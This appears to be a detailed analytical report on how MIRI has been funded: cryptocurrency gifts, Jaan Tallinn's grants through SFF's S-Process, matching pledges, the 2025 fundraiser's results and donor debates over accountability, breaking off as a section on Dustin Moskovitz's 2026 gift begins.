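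After the gifts of 2021, MIRI no longer needed to ask for donations, and it was also spending less while it regrouped. It had planned a fundraiser for 2024, but reported that it had spent less than expected that year and that its investments had done well (MIRI, 2024). It still had just over two years of reserves, the minimum it aimed for, and published a short update inviting donations instead.

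The two cryptocurrency gifts were the largest of these causes, bringing in about $20 million. MIRI also spent about $5.3 million less from 2021 to 2024 than it would have at its 2020 rate. Investments added only about $0.8 million from 2022 to 2024, because a $2.14 million loss in 2022 offset most of the gains of about $1.54 million in 2023 and $1.42 million in 2024. They better explain why MIRI could put off a fundraiser in 2024 than why it went so many years without one. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant also helped by letting MIRI save most of the new money.

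The two cryptocurrency gifts made up about two thirds of MIRI's net assets at the end of 2021. Without them, and with the same spending and other donations, MIRI would have had almost nothing left by the end of 2023, whether or not investment gains and losses are counted. In practice, MIRI would have had to cut its budget or appeal to donors long before then, just as it was deciding to give up research as its main work.

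The gifts let MIRI choose its new strategy before knowing whether donors would pay for it. When it announced the strategy, it had enough money to last almost three years. An organisation that depended on a yearly appeal would have needed to persuade its supporters much sooner, and might have lost some of them or moved more cautiously.

The long gap left MIRI raising little from donors, though. In 2024 it spent only $22,430 on fundraising and received $173,568 in contributions apart from grants, less than 3% of its total spending. It had 745 contributors in 2017. By the end of 2024, its leaders did not know how many of the people who had paid for alignment research would also support communications and policy work, because they had not seriously asked anyone in five years.

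### Did MIRI come to rely on cryptocurrency donors?

The gifts of 2017 and 2021 would bring the anonymous investor's total to $16.6 million, more than the $14.76 million that Open Philanthropy gave for MIRI's own work. The two gifts of May 2021 alone equal about a third of all the contributions MIRI reported from 2010 to 2024.

The $16.6 million figure is uncertain because MIRI's accounts of who gave the money conflict. MIRI wrote in its 2021 announcement that the MKR donor had also given the $1.01 million in 2017. But its transparency page lists the largest contributor as an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave "in 2018 and 2021", and lists the 2017 investor separately as a "different" person. The 2024 version of the page has the same wording.

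If the page is right, the largest donor gave $15.6 million plus a sum in 2018 that MIRI has not published. That sum could be large, because MIRI reported $5.52 million in contributions for 2018 and only about $2.35 million of it came from Open Philanthropy and the December fundraiser. The announcement dates from the time of the gift, when MIRI had just dealt with the donor, but the page may correct a mistake in it. Whichever is right, the donor gave more for MIRI's own work than Open Philanthropy did.

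However, reliance usually also means expecting the money and planning a budget around it, as MIRI did with Open Philanthropy's grants. The large cryptocurrency gifts were few and came at long intervals, from people MIRI could not count on to give again. Between booms, these donations nearly stopped, as they did in the 2018 fundraiser. MIRI relied on cryptocurrency donors for its savings, which funded several years of its work, but it never had a dependable income from these donors.

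Buterin's giving fits this pattern. He probably made no large gift to MIRI after May 2021, and possibly none at all. MIRI listed his total as $5,411,216 in April 2026, which is $1,033,057 without the ether he gave in May 2021. MIRI had written in 2021 that his earlier donations came to "over $1M", which would account for the whole remainder. This is an inference from two published figures, one of them rounded, and they don't show why he would have stopped. He might have done so because of the change in strategy, but equally because MIRI had plenty of money and had stopped asking.

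MIRI noted in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that cryptocurrency holders had given substantially in boom years, and that a falling market in late 2025 might have reduced their donations to that winter's appeal.

The link is not strict, since an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million in January 2026, soon after that fall. This donor is very probably the "different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2026" listed on MIRI's transparency page between Buterin and Tallinn, apparently in order of size. The 2021 donors gave while MIRI was still looking for a research plan, whereas this one gave to complete a fundraiser in which MIRI had asked for money to expand its communications and governance teams.

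## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn is the largest donor known to have supported MIRI both before and after its turn to advocacy. He is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, and he co-founded two organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. He was also an early investor in DeepMind, an advanced AI developer that is now part of Google, and in 2021 he led the first large funding round for Anthropic, another such developer.

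### Three channels

MIRI lists $1,631,447 from Tallinn himself, $1,101,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). These total $6.1 million, but some of the money came from people other than Tallinn, and some was probably for projects whose funds MIRI only holds.

The direct gifts are hard to date. MIRI counts Tallinn as a recent contributor, but he may have given nearly all of the $1.63 million while MIRI was still a research institute.

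BERI is a charity that supports work on risks to human survival. Tallinn supplied much of the money it gave away, but MIRI's list does not show how much of the $1.1 million BERI gave MIRI came from him. That total includes $300,000 in 2020, half of what MIRI had expected when it estimated its reserves. The shortfall was about 4% of MIRI's planned yearly spending at the time. MIRI reported it in the same post that announced Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant.

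SFF took over most of BERI's grantmaking around that time. It organises the assessment of applications, and participating donors, whom it calls funders, then pay most of the grants themselves. In the first half of 2020, for example, MIRI was to receive $280,000 from Tallinn, $40,000 from Jed McCaleb and $20,000 from SFF's own money, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020).

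| SFF round | For MIRI itself | For projects whose money went through MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | none | $100,000 (AI Impacts) |
| First half of 2020 | $340,000 | $60,000 (AI Impacts) |
| Second half of 2020 | $543,000 | none |
| First half of 2021 | none | $303,000 (AI Impacts) |
| Second half of 2021 | none | none |
| Second half of 2023 | none | $341,000 (AI Impacts) |
| 2024 | $54,000 | $103,000 (Eisenstat research, shared with another charity) |
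| 2025 | $1,607,000 | $593,000 (Eisenstat research, shared with another charity) |

The grants in the table to MIRI itself total $883,000 before 2023 and $1,661,000 since. All of the earlier money dates from 2020, and nearly all of the later money from 2025. *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists the larger of the 2020 grants, which Tallinn alone paid.

Tallinn's support through SFF therefore has a long gap. Neither *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) nor *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a grant for MIRI's own work. SFF assesses organisations that apply, and MIRI may not have applied, since it had little reason to in the year it received almost $20 million in cryptocurrency.

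MIRI's share of SFF's money has fallen even though the amounts for MIRI have grown. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* put the total distributed in 2020 at about $5.4 million, of which MIRI's grants made up 16%. MIRI's 2025 recommendation was much larger, but it was less than 5% of a round worth almost $35 million.

The grants in the table total $2,544,000, which is $828,000 less than the $3,372,000 that MIRI credits to SFF. The table does not cover the two rounds of 2022 or the first of 2023, and a grant to MIRI in any of those would explain part of the difference. MIRI may also have counted money for the projects it hosts, as it apparently did with Open Philanthropy. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) includes $546,000 for AI Impacts. That grant, Tallinn's $179,000 for AI Impacts in late 2023 and the $103,000 for Eisenstat's research in 2024 add up to exactly $828,000.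 The match is suggestive, but there are enough grants of this kind for some combination to match by chance, and this combination leaves out the AI Impacts grants from before 2022.

### How SFF decides

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". A small group of recommenders reads the applications. For each applicant, every recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, each time allocating some money where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good. The recommenders discuss the results, change their estimates if persuaded, and run the simulation again.

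The funder makes similar estimates about the recommenders, and these determine how much money each recommender directs. The funder can adjust the grants at the end.

Suppose two recommenders, Ada and Ben, are dividing $500,000 between a campaign and a laboratory. They rate the value of each successive $100,000 as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, for the campaign | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
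| Ada, for the laboratory | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben, for the campaign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, for the laboratory | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The funder trusts Ada with $300,000 and Ben with $200,000. Ada goes first and gives $100,000 to the campaign, which she rates at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the laboratory. On her next turn, Ada gives the campaign another $100,000 because she rates that at 8 and a second $100,000 for the laboratory at 6. Ben gives the laboratory his remaining $100,000. Ada gives her last $100,000 to the campaign too, because she rates it at 5 there and at 4 for the laboratory. The campaign ends up with $300,000, although Ben thinks it is worthless.

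If the funder had instead trusted Ada with $100,000 and Ben with $400,000, the campaign would have received $100,000 and the laboratory $400,000, without either recommender changing their opinion. Tallinn can therefore let other people judge each applicant and still greatly influence the result by choosing whom to trust.

SFF designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and it warns that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion. Open Philanthropy's averaged votes also gave enthusiasts a lot of influence, but SFF's method gives them more, which suits an organisation like MIRI that divides opinion.

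### Who favoured MIRI in 2025

The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, with six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, 97% of MIRI's total for the round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The Main Track recommended $46,000 and the Fairness Track nothing.

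Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were two of the Main Track's six recommenders. That track supplied only 3% of the money, so their votes cannot account for much of it. Recommenders discuss applications with each other, but the published figures do not show whether either man discussed MIRI.

The Freedom Track's members were Nell Watson, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and one person who chose to remain anonymous. MIRI's list of past contributors includes Mowshowitz, with $25,010. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that he and Watson had also served on the track the year before, when it supplied all of MIRI's much smaller grant. The track had about four times as much money to direct in 2025, which explains only part of a twenty-nine-fold increase. MIRI may have asked for more that year, since its reserves had fallen and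 it was spending heavily on its book.

SFF also runs a simulated recommender that averages the estimates of all twelve people. In 2025 it directed $3.58 million, including $676,000 to the research organisation FAR AI, but nothing to MIRI. By then the Freedom Track's money may already have met MIRI's most valuable needs, so this result does not necessarily mean that the twelve people, on average, thought its work worthless.

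MIRI would have gained little if the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had had a bigger budget. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates that with another $15 million, the recommenders would have added $160,000 for MIRI and $1.21 million for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The recommendation for MIRI was large because a few recommenders strongly favored it, and they had already given it most of what they thought it could use well.

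### The matching pledge

Most of MIRI's $1,607,000 depended on donations from others. SFF had already awarded MIRI $215,000 as a speculation grant, an early payment for applicants who need money before a round ends. The other $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, the largest of 29 in the round. Tallinn would pay a dollar for each dollar that MIRI received from other donors by 31 December 2025, up to that limit. The $215,000 may also have depended on matching, because $0.88 million of the round's speculation grants did, and SFF did not name their recipients.

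MIRI had volunteered for this arrangement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that applicants choose whether to ask for a match, at what rate and by what deadline. The algorithm gives extra weight to those who ask. SFF estimates how much good the grant and the outside donations it attracts would do together, and divides that by the good the grant would do alone. If the recommenders' figures give 16 for the two together and 10 for the grant alone, the algorithm multiplies their ratings of that applicant by 1.6. MIRI risked losing some of the money in return for a better chance of a large recommendation.

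SFF justifies the extra weight by arguing that a $100,000 pledge that attracts another $100,000 does more good than a plain $100,000 grant. That depends on whether the other donors would have given anyway, and SFF's rules include no check for this. A donation that arrives in time counts even if the donor promised it before SFF announced the pledge or had never heard of the pledge.

Suppose that MIRI's donors would have given $1 million before the deadline without a match. If the pledge persuades them to give $1,392,000, MIRI ends up with $392,000 more than if Tallinn had given $1,392,000 unconditionally. If they still give only $1 million, Tallinn pays only $1 million, and MIRI ends up with $392,000 less than it would have had with the unconditional grant.

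Even donations that are new to MIRI may not increase total funding for work on AI risk. Twenty-eight other organisations had pledges from the same round, and many of them probably appeal to the same donors. A donor who moves a gift from one of them to MIRI because MIRI's deadline is earlier does not increase the total.

A match can still be useful to a funder who is unsure how much an organisation should receive. One of SFF's stated aims is to defer to other donors "to some extent" on that question. Tallinn keeps his money if few people give, and many donations would be some evidence that others value the work too. MIRI had little such evidence to offer after six years without a fundraiser, and it presented the matching pledge to its donors in December 2025.

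But the amount donated is a poor measure of the number of donors. SFF accepts donations from foundations, companies and very rich individuals, and excludes only money from SFF or Tallinn, directly or indirectly. A single gift of $1,392,000 would have released the whole pledge. To judge how widely people supported MIRI's advocacy, Tallinn would have had to look at the number of donors and whether they were new. He could do this because MIRI had to send SFF copies of its acknowledgments to donors before it could claim the money.

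### Tallinn and slowing AI development

Tallinn had publicly favoured slowing AI development before MIRI made a halt its main aim. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. MIRI's position is much stronger than the letter's, and Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little.

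Tallinn had also begun to fund campaigners. In the second half of 2023 he gave $20,000 to the protest group PauseAI and $118,900 to two projects with "moratorium" in their names, all through a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants. These sums were small compared with the $9.62 million that Lightspeed recommended in that round, but they came before MIRI announced its new strategy.

His views make his continued support for MIRI unsurprising, but they do not explain the amounts. In 2024, in the first SFF round after the announcement, the recommenders proposed $54,000 for MIRI and $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another advocacy organisation. Tallinn was evidently willing to fund advocacy on a large scale, but the recommenders favoured another recipient. He could have given MIRI more, because funders are free to make grants that the process does not endorse. In 2023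 he gave $1 million on his own initiative to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, far more than the $223,000 that SFF's process recommended.

Tallinn also still funds alignment research. The $593,000 for Eisenstat's programme in 2025 was for the kind of work that MIRI had largely stopped doing, and SFF recommended money for several other independent alignment researchers in the same round. Because Tallinn was funding both research and advocacy, MIRI's move from one to the other did not give him the reason to leave in 2024 that it would have given a funder who backed MIRI only for its mathematics.

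### Did MIRI rely on Tallinn?

The grants through SFF and BERI in 2020 came to almost $1.2 million, or 15% of what MIRI spent that year, though this was much less than Open Philanthropy's contribution. In 2024, SFF's recommendation came to less than 1% of MIRI's spending. All the contributions MIRI lists from the three channels equal about a tenth of what it spent from 2010 to 2025.

At least until 2025, this funding was too small to say that MIRI relied on it. The 2025 recommendation equalled 21% of MIRI's spending that year and, if MIRI received all of it and recorded it that year, 35% of its revenue. Losing the money would have hurt MIRI more in 2025 than in 2020, because it no longer had a large institutional funder and its savings were shrinking. Even so, the savings left at the end of 2025 would have covered about nineteen months at the same rate of spending.

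## The return to public appeals, 2024 and 2025

In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser since its turn to advocacy. It had planned one for 2024 but dropped it. A post from late 2024 described the new work and invited donations, but MIRI told readers that it was not in urgent need of more money. It expected to end that year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

MIRI based this on projected spending of $5.6 million in 2024 and $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. Its tax return later showed expenses of $6.51 million for 2024. More than half of the $0.91 million difference was probably money for AI Impacts, which MIRI may not have counted as its own spending.

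In 2024, MIRI mainly wanted information from its supporters, because it did not know how many earlier funders would back the new work. It hoped that donations, or even expressions of interest, would give it an early idea of how far it could expand.

MIRI thought the new work might be easier to fund. Scientists and the public were paying more attention to the possibility of human extinction from AI, and the case for MIRI's work had become simpler. In 2017, a donor who wanted to judge the research had to understand papers like "Logical Induction", or trust someone who did. The argument for advocacy was that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic if anyone built it too early, that "we're nowhere near ready", and that few scientists were candidly telling policymakers this.

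MIRI said it would have to change its plans drastically if the work proved harder to fund, but it gave no particular reasons why that might happen. Two reasons seem likely. Donors who had paid for mathematical research might not want to pay for a campaign, and those who did want a campaign could by then choose among several organisations, whereas MIRI had once been almost alone in its field.

The post brought in little money. MIRI received $173,568 in contributions other than grants in all of 2024. But this is weak evidence about donors' opinions, since few people are quick to give to a charity that has just said it has enough money.

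### How MIRI arrived at $6 million

A year later, MIRI had much less money. On 2 December 2025, MIRI (2025) told its newsletter readers that it had enough for 15 months of work and wanted to raise this to 24.

In the appeal, MIRI (2025) estimated that it would spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and finish the year with $10 million without further donations. Its budget for 2026 was uncertain, with a median projection of $8 million. Two years at that rate would cost $16 million, so MIRI was $6 million short. SFF had promised to match the first $1.6 million, which left $4.4 million for donors to give.

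The target depended heavily on MIRI's policy of holding two years of reserves. MIRI had aimed for a year and a half in 2017, and for one year before that. By the 2017 standard it would have been only $2 million short in 2025, and by the older standard it would not have been short at all. MIRI wanted the larger reserve so that it could hire and begin long projects with more confidence. Missing the target would therefore have made it more cautious, but would not have forced it to close anything immediately.

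MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million, with $8.4 million to come from donors. It thought its spending could exceed $10 million a year if it grew quickly. With $10 million in reserves and another $10 million from the appeal, it could have spent at about that rate for two years.

MIRI divided the $8 million budget as follows. It rounded the figures, so they do not add up exactly.

| Planned spending in 2026 | Staff ($m) | Other costs ($m) | Total ($m) |
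|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Outreach | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Research | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The last row is again mostly governance work, so donations in 2025 mainly funded advocacy and the study of how governments could halt AI development.

New staff accounted for $0.6 million to $1 million of the budget, or $1.2 million to $2 million over two years, so most of the $6 million was for keeping MIRI running at roughly its existing size.

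The communications team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI wanted to add people to follow AI news and coordinate responses to it, maintain relationships with allies, and measure which arguments worked. It did not yet know whether it could afford one or two new members or many more. The governance team had mostly studied large questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI. MIRI now wanted the team to prepare detailed proposals that politicians could use immediately.

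MIRI told donors that its bestselling book would not help pay for all this, because producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned.

### What the appeal raised

Donors gave $1,802,437, according to MIRI, which was 41% of the $4.4 million it had hoped to receive from them. SFF's match brought the total to about $3.4 million, or 57% of the $6 million target.

For most of December, MIRI seemed likely to raise much less than it did. It received $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on 31 December. Earlier in the month, when donors had given only about $273,000, one supporter worried publicly that MIRI would lose more than $1 million of the match, and gave about $1,000 that day. A part-time SFF employee thought a poor response would also make SFF less enthusiastic about funding MIRI in future.

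A late rush is normal for American charities, because a gift must arrive or be in the post by 31 December to count for that year's taxes. The match had the same deadline, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the match or the tax deadline prompted people to give. The amount raised is some evidence that the match mattered, because MIRI (2025) first announced that it had raised "just over $1.6M", almost exactly enough to secure the whole match. MIRI also believed that many donors gave in the last days to close the gap. If so, an appeal without a match would probably have raised less.

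The total rose to $1.8 million when MIRI added money that arrived in early 2026 but counted toward December. This included cheques posted before the deadline, employers' matching gifts, and grants from donor-advised funds, which are accounts people use to set money aside for charity.

MIRI published two totals for the appeal, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437. Both include the same amount from donors, so the $7,000 difference must come from the match. The lower total uses a rounded match of $1.6 million, while the higher one implies a match of $1,607,000, the amount SFF recommended for MIRI in 2025. This suggests that the whole recommendation depended on matching, including the $215,000 that SFF had awarded early.

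MIRI planned to spend $8 million in 2026, so $3.4 million would pay for about five months of its work, and the donors' own gifts alone would pay for less than three. To cover the budget from such gifts, MIRI would have needed more than four times as much every year. The appeal found support for advocacy, but far too little to fund it on the scale MIRI intended. MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising more money, until two large donors gave it $12.9 million early that year.

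### Was it MIRI's largest fundraiser?

MIRI described the December appeal as its largest fundraiser ever. Whether that is right depends on the match.

The comparison goes back at least to 2015, when Soares (2015) also announced MIRI's biggest fundraiser yet. The table's last column excludes money from matching campaigns but includes employers' matching payments, because MIRI's 2025 figure for donors' gifts includes them.

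| Fundraiser | Donors | Total ($m) | Without matching campaigns ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (summer) | 263 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2016 | 251 | 0.59 | not published |
| 2017 | 358 | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| 2018 | 348 | 0.95 | about 0.65 |
| 2019 | 259 | 0.60 | about 0.56 |
| 2025 | about 350 | 3.41 | 1.80 |

MIRI's claim of a record is accurate, but the record depended on a single funder's matching pledge. The 2025 appeal raised $0.9 million more than the one in 2017 with matching funds included, but donors gave about $400,000 less when those funds are excluded. Inflation also narrows the gap between the totals. US consumer prices rose by roughly 30% over those eight years, so the $2.5 million raised in 2017 would be worth about $3.3 million in 2025.

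The cryptocurrency boom helped the 2017 drive, and the weak market of late 2025 may have reduced giving to the new appeal, as MIRI suggested. MIRI has not published how much of the 2025 money came in cryptocurrency, so outsiders cannot check the size of this effect. But donors gave only about $850,000 in ordinary money in 2017. Cryptocurrency probably made up no more than half of the 2025 donations, because the market was falling. If so, MIRI received more ordinary money for advocacy in 2025 than it had for research in 2017, its best year.

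The appeals of 2018 and 2019 are probably a fairer comparison, since neither took place in a boom. Donors gave roughly three times as much in 2025 as in either of those years. MIRI also relied on several matching campaigns in 2018, including one by Facebook that ran out of money within 16 seconds. Matching helped both the research appeals and the advocacy appeal, but it made up a much larger share of the total in 2025.

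MIRI had missed fundraising targets before. It raised $589,248 against a goal of $750,000 in 2016, and 60% of its $1 million goal in 2019, almost the same proportion as in 2025. A shortfall of this size does not by itself show that donors rejected the new strategy.

The number of donors hardly changed, however. About 350 people gave in 2025, compared with 358 in 2017 and 348 in 2018, even though AI had since become a common topic of conversation, Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestseller, and their interviews had reached millions of people. MIRI had thought a simpler argument might make its work easier to fund, and it may well have, but the extra money came from larger gifts. The average gift was about $5,150 in 2025, up from less than $2,000 in 2018.

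### Returning and new donors

MIRI classified 155 of the 350 donors as returning and 195 as new. Returning donors gave about $1.12 million, or 62% of the money, and new donors gave about $685,000, or 38%. Returning donors gave roughly $7,200 each on average, compared with $3,500 for new donors.

These averages are probably far from what a typical donor gave. MIRI thanked about 50 people who had each given around $5,000 or more. It did not say how much they gave altogether, but its published breakdown of 2017 gifts allows an estimate. That year, 75 people gave between $500 and $5,000 each, for a total of $113,556. About 235 others gave less than $500 each, or less than $118,000 in total. If the 300 smaller donors of 2025 gave at a similar rate, they gave a little over $220,000. The other 50 would then have given almost $1.6 million, or more than $30,000 each.

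By that estimate, most donors gave a few hundred dollars, and about a seventh of donors gave nearly nine tenths of the money. MIRI called its supporters "small donors", which is true only in comparison with SFF and the people who had given it millions. Because so few people gave most of the money, a single gift of $100,000 would change the split between old and new donors by more than five percentage points.

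The returning donors are the best evidence that people who paid for research were willing to pay for advocacy. Together they gave almost twice what the 2019 fundraiser raised. Several of the donors MIRI thanked by name had certainly supported it in its research years. Richard Schwall, Simon Sáfár and Clifford Hyra were apparently among those who got up early for Facebook's matching event in 2019. Schwall, Edwin Evans and Blake Borgeson are each listed by MIRI as having contributed more than $500,000 in total. They had given a great deal before MIRI turned to advocacy, and they knew that it had changed.

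But a "returning" donor is anyone who had given before. Someone who first gave in 2023 because of Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* would count as returning in 2025 without ever having supported MIRI's mathematical research.

It is also impossible to tell how many former donors refused to give. The 155 who came back are only about 3% of everyone who has ever contributed to MIRI, but many of the others gave once, long ago, and would not have given again whatever MIRI did. The returning donors would equal only about a fifth of the 745 people who gave in 2017. Some of those who did not return may have objected to advocacy. Others may have lost money on cryptocurrency, chosen a newer AI safety charity, or lost touch with MIRI, which had not run an appeal for six years.

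The long gap could also have made support look stronger than it was. People who would have given MIRI $1,000 every year may have given several thousand at once when it asked. In that case the 2025 total reflects several years' worth of giving, and a yearly appeal would raise less. Only a second appeal could show whether this happened.

The new donors' motives are easier to infer. They had not donated to MIRI when it focused on research, and all of them gave after MIRI had spent two years explaining in public that it wanted to halt the development of superintelligence. Their $685,000 is therefore fairly clear evidence of support for advocacy, though it equals less than 9% of MIRI's planned spending for 2026.

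MIRI kept enough old supporters and gained enough new ones for an advocacy appeal to raise more than its last two research appeals had. This partly answered the question MIRI had asked in 2024. There were still few donors, however, and MIRI's plans still depended on much larger gifts.

### The dispute over accountability

Some of the people MIRI asked for money thought it had not told them enough about what their money would achieve. Donors had made a similar complaint in 2019, before the turn to advocacy, when they told MIRI that they could not judge research they were not allowed to read. Advocacy is public, so donors can see the work itself, such as a book or an advertisement, but its effect on a government's decisions is very hard to measure.

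The complaint came up again in 2024, when a reader of MIRI's end-of-year update on the EA Forum found it strange that the post gave barely any details of the year's work, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other organisations. A member of the communications team accepted the point. MIRI had spent much of the year hiring and preparing long projects that it was not ready to announce. The staff member thought it reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal the following year.

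Elsewhere on the forum, a member of MIRI's communications team gave a similar explanation of why 2024 looked quiet from outside. They also said that MIRI did some work in Washington, but that its charity status limited this. US charities may do only a certain amount of lobbying (attempts to influence particular laws).

MIRI's 2025 appeal was much more detailed. It listed interviews, reports, meetings with policymakers and testimony to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. A reader on the EA Forum still asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. The reader suggested that, for any projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could publish roughly how many hours it had spent on them and whether they were continuing. Secrecy seemed a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public, though it might suit an organisation that relied on a few large private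 donors.

Duncan Sabien, the MIRI employee who answered, said that MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without exhaustively justifying every one. Secrecy was not the main reason, he said, and MIRI did publish some lists and budgets. He said MIRI was asking for money only from donors who were content to fund a series of experiments aimed at reducing the risk from superintelligence, knowing that most would fail. In his view, donors who wanted to buy "a specific known product" should give MIRI less. He said MIRI had posted the appeal on the EA Forum for the few readers who might be interested, and because of the two communities' shared history.

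The reader was not satisfied and wanted to know which of MIRI's projects had been great successes, how MIRI knew, and which failures had been reasonable bets at the time. The reader also wanted to know how much each project had cost and what the record suggested about the next ones. Several other charities on the forum also changed direction often or ran very different projects from year to year, and they still had to answer such questions to get money from donors who cared about effectiveness.

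Sabien replied with personal opinions, not an official account. Sabien defended the failed research push of 2020 and 2021, and counted both the book and the older mathematical research as clear successes, the latter because other researchers now relied on ideas it had produced. In Sabien's view, small, clear projects with a committed leader tended to work best. When MIRI's staff privately estimated a project's chance of success, they seemed to be right about as often as they expected.

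This last claim is the sort of evidence the critics wanted, but they could not check it because MIRI has not published the estimates. Sabien did not give a cost for any project, and MIRI's appeal did not give one for the book, though the book was MIRI's main output that year.

Sabien was right that a list of results can be a poor guide to an organisation that makes risky bets. Suppose MIRI tries ten projects and judges that each has a one-in-ten chance of great success. All ten will fail about 35% of the time if MIRI is right, and about 90% of the time if the true chance is one in a hundred. A donor who saw ten failures should become more doubtful of MIRI, but could not be sure that its judgment was bad.

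However, the same reasoning makes a full record more useful to the donors Sabien had in mind. Someone who accepts that most projects will fail cannot learn much from one or two of them, and needs to see as many as possible, preferably with the odds MIRI gave each one beforehand. Such a donor might give MIRI money without proof of success, but that does not justify leaving the donor to guess what MIRI tried. Open Philanthropy took a similar attitude to risk, and it still spent months examining MIRI's papers before its first grant.

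Another critic argued that MIRI should expect close scrutiny because it was asking for $6 million to $10 million that might otherwise go to very poor people, farmed animals or other AI safety work, and because it hoped to change government policies. The critic doubted Yudkowsky understood deep learning well enough to be so confident about it. The critic also thought MIRI's staff responded badly to disagreement, and that this would matter more now that their job was to persuade people. Sabien answered that MIRI's argument had never depended on which technology developers used, since any sufficiently powerful system would be very hard to make safe. The critic later checked the original comments and withdrew some recollections of what Yudkowsky had said years before.

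This part of the argument was about whether MIRI was right, which no list of outputs could settle. Donors who think MIRI's warnings are mistaken have no reason to pay for them, however many people they reach. Even donors who agree with MIRI still have to ask whether its campaign is working.

MIRI reported that the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, that interviews with its authors had millions of views, and that several members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. These results show that MIRI can get people's attention. But MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence, and did not know how far its conversations with policymakers would lead to action.

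Even people who share MIRI's aims find its communications hard to judge. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign about the risk of extinction, with plans for a video in cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) welcomed the investment but doubted that the advertisement would persuade anyone new to the subject, because it did not define superintelligence or explain its dangers, and most people already agree that human extinction would be bad. Another reader thought the advertisement seemed fine because many people already distrust AI companies. Neither had data on how audiences responded. The person MIRI had hoped to hire to measure its communications could help settle such disagreements if MIRI published the results.

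MIRI had apparently not launched another appeal by early December 2026. Its autumn updates covered its policy work, its new AI news channel and a giveaway of the book. After the large gifts at the start of the year, it had little need to ask the public for money, and so less need to satisfy the readers who had asked for a record of its results.

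## Dustin Moskovitz and the $10 million gift of 2026

Early in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million, its second-largest known single gift, after the cryptocurrency donation of $15.6 million in 2021. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had also supplied most of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020, but those grants were mainly for research, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers had decided their size. Between those grants and the 2026 gift, Moskovitz argued in public about which groups he was willing to fund. By the time of the gift, MIRI was mainly an advocacy organisation, and it credited the money to Moskovitz by name.

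### Who pays when Open Philanthropy recommends

Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and he and Tuna give much of it away through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff looked for promising organisations, investigated them and recommended grants, which Good Ventures paid. For years Good Ventures apparently accepted almost every recommendation, so people said that Open Philanthropy "funded" an organisation. When Open Philanthropy declined to fund one, they could reasonably assume its staff thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

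That assumption stopped being safe in 2024, when Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced that Good Ventures would leave several small areas, which together had received less than 5% of its yearly giving. Good Ventures also no longer planned to expand into new causes in the near term. Berger's only example of work it would not fund was research on whether digital minds could matter morally. He said Good Ventures had made the decision itself rather than leaving Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits.

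Suppose Open Philanthropy's staff thought a $1 million grant to a policy group would be one of their best of the year. Before 2024, they would have recommended it, and Good Ventures would almost certainly have paid. Afterwards, if the group worked in an area Good Ventures had left, the staff would have had to look for another donor. The group might have received nothing, even though the staff's opinion of it had not changed.

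Luke Muehlhauser, whose team handled AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, agreed later in 2024 that people should stop saying "Open Philanthropy is funding" something. He said Open Philanthropy advised more than twenty other donors and had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them in the past year to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding. A critic estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, including for his own team.

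Good Ventures later relaxed its position. By October 2025 it was willing to support work on digital minds, and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller subjects.

### The dispute over organisations like MIRI

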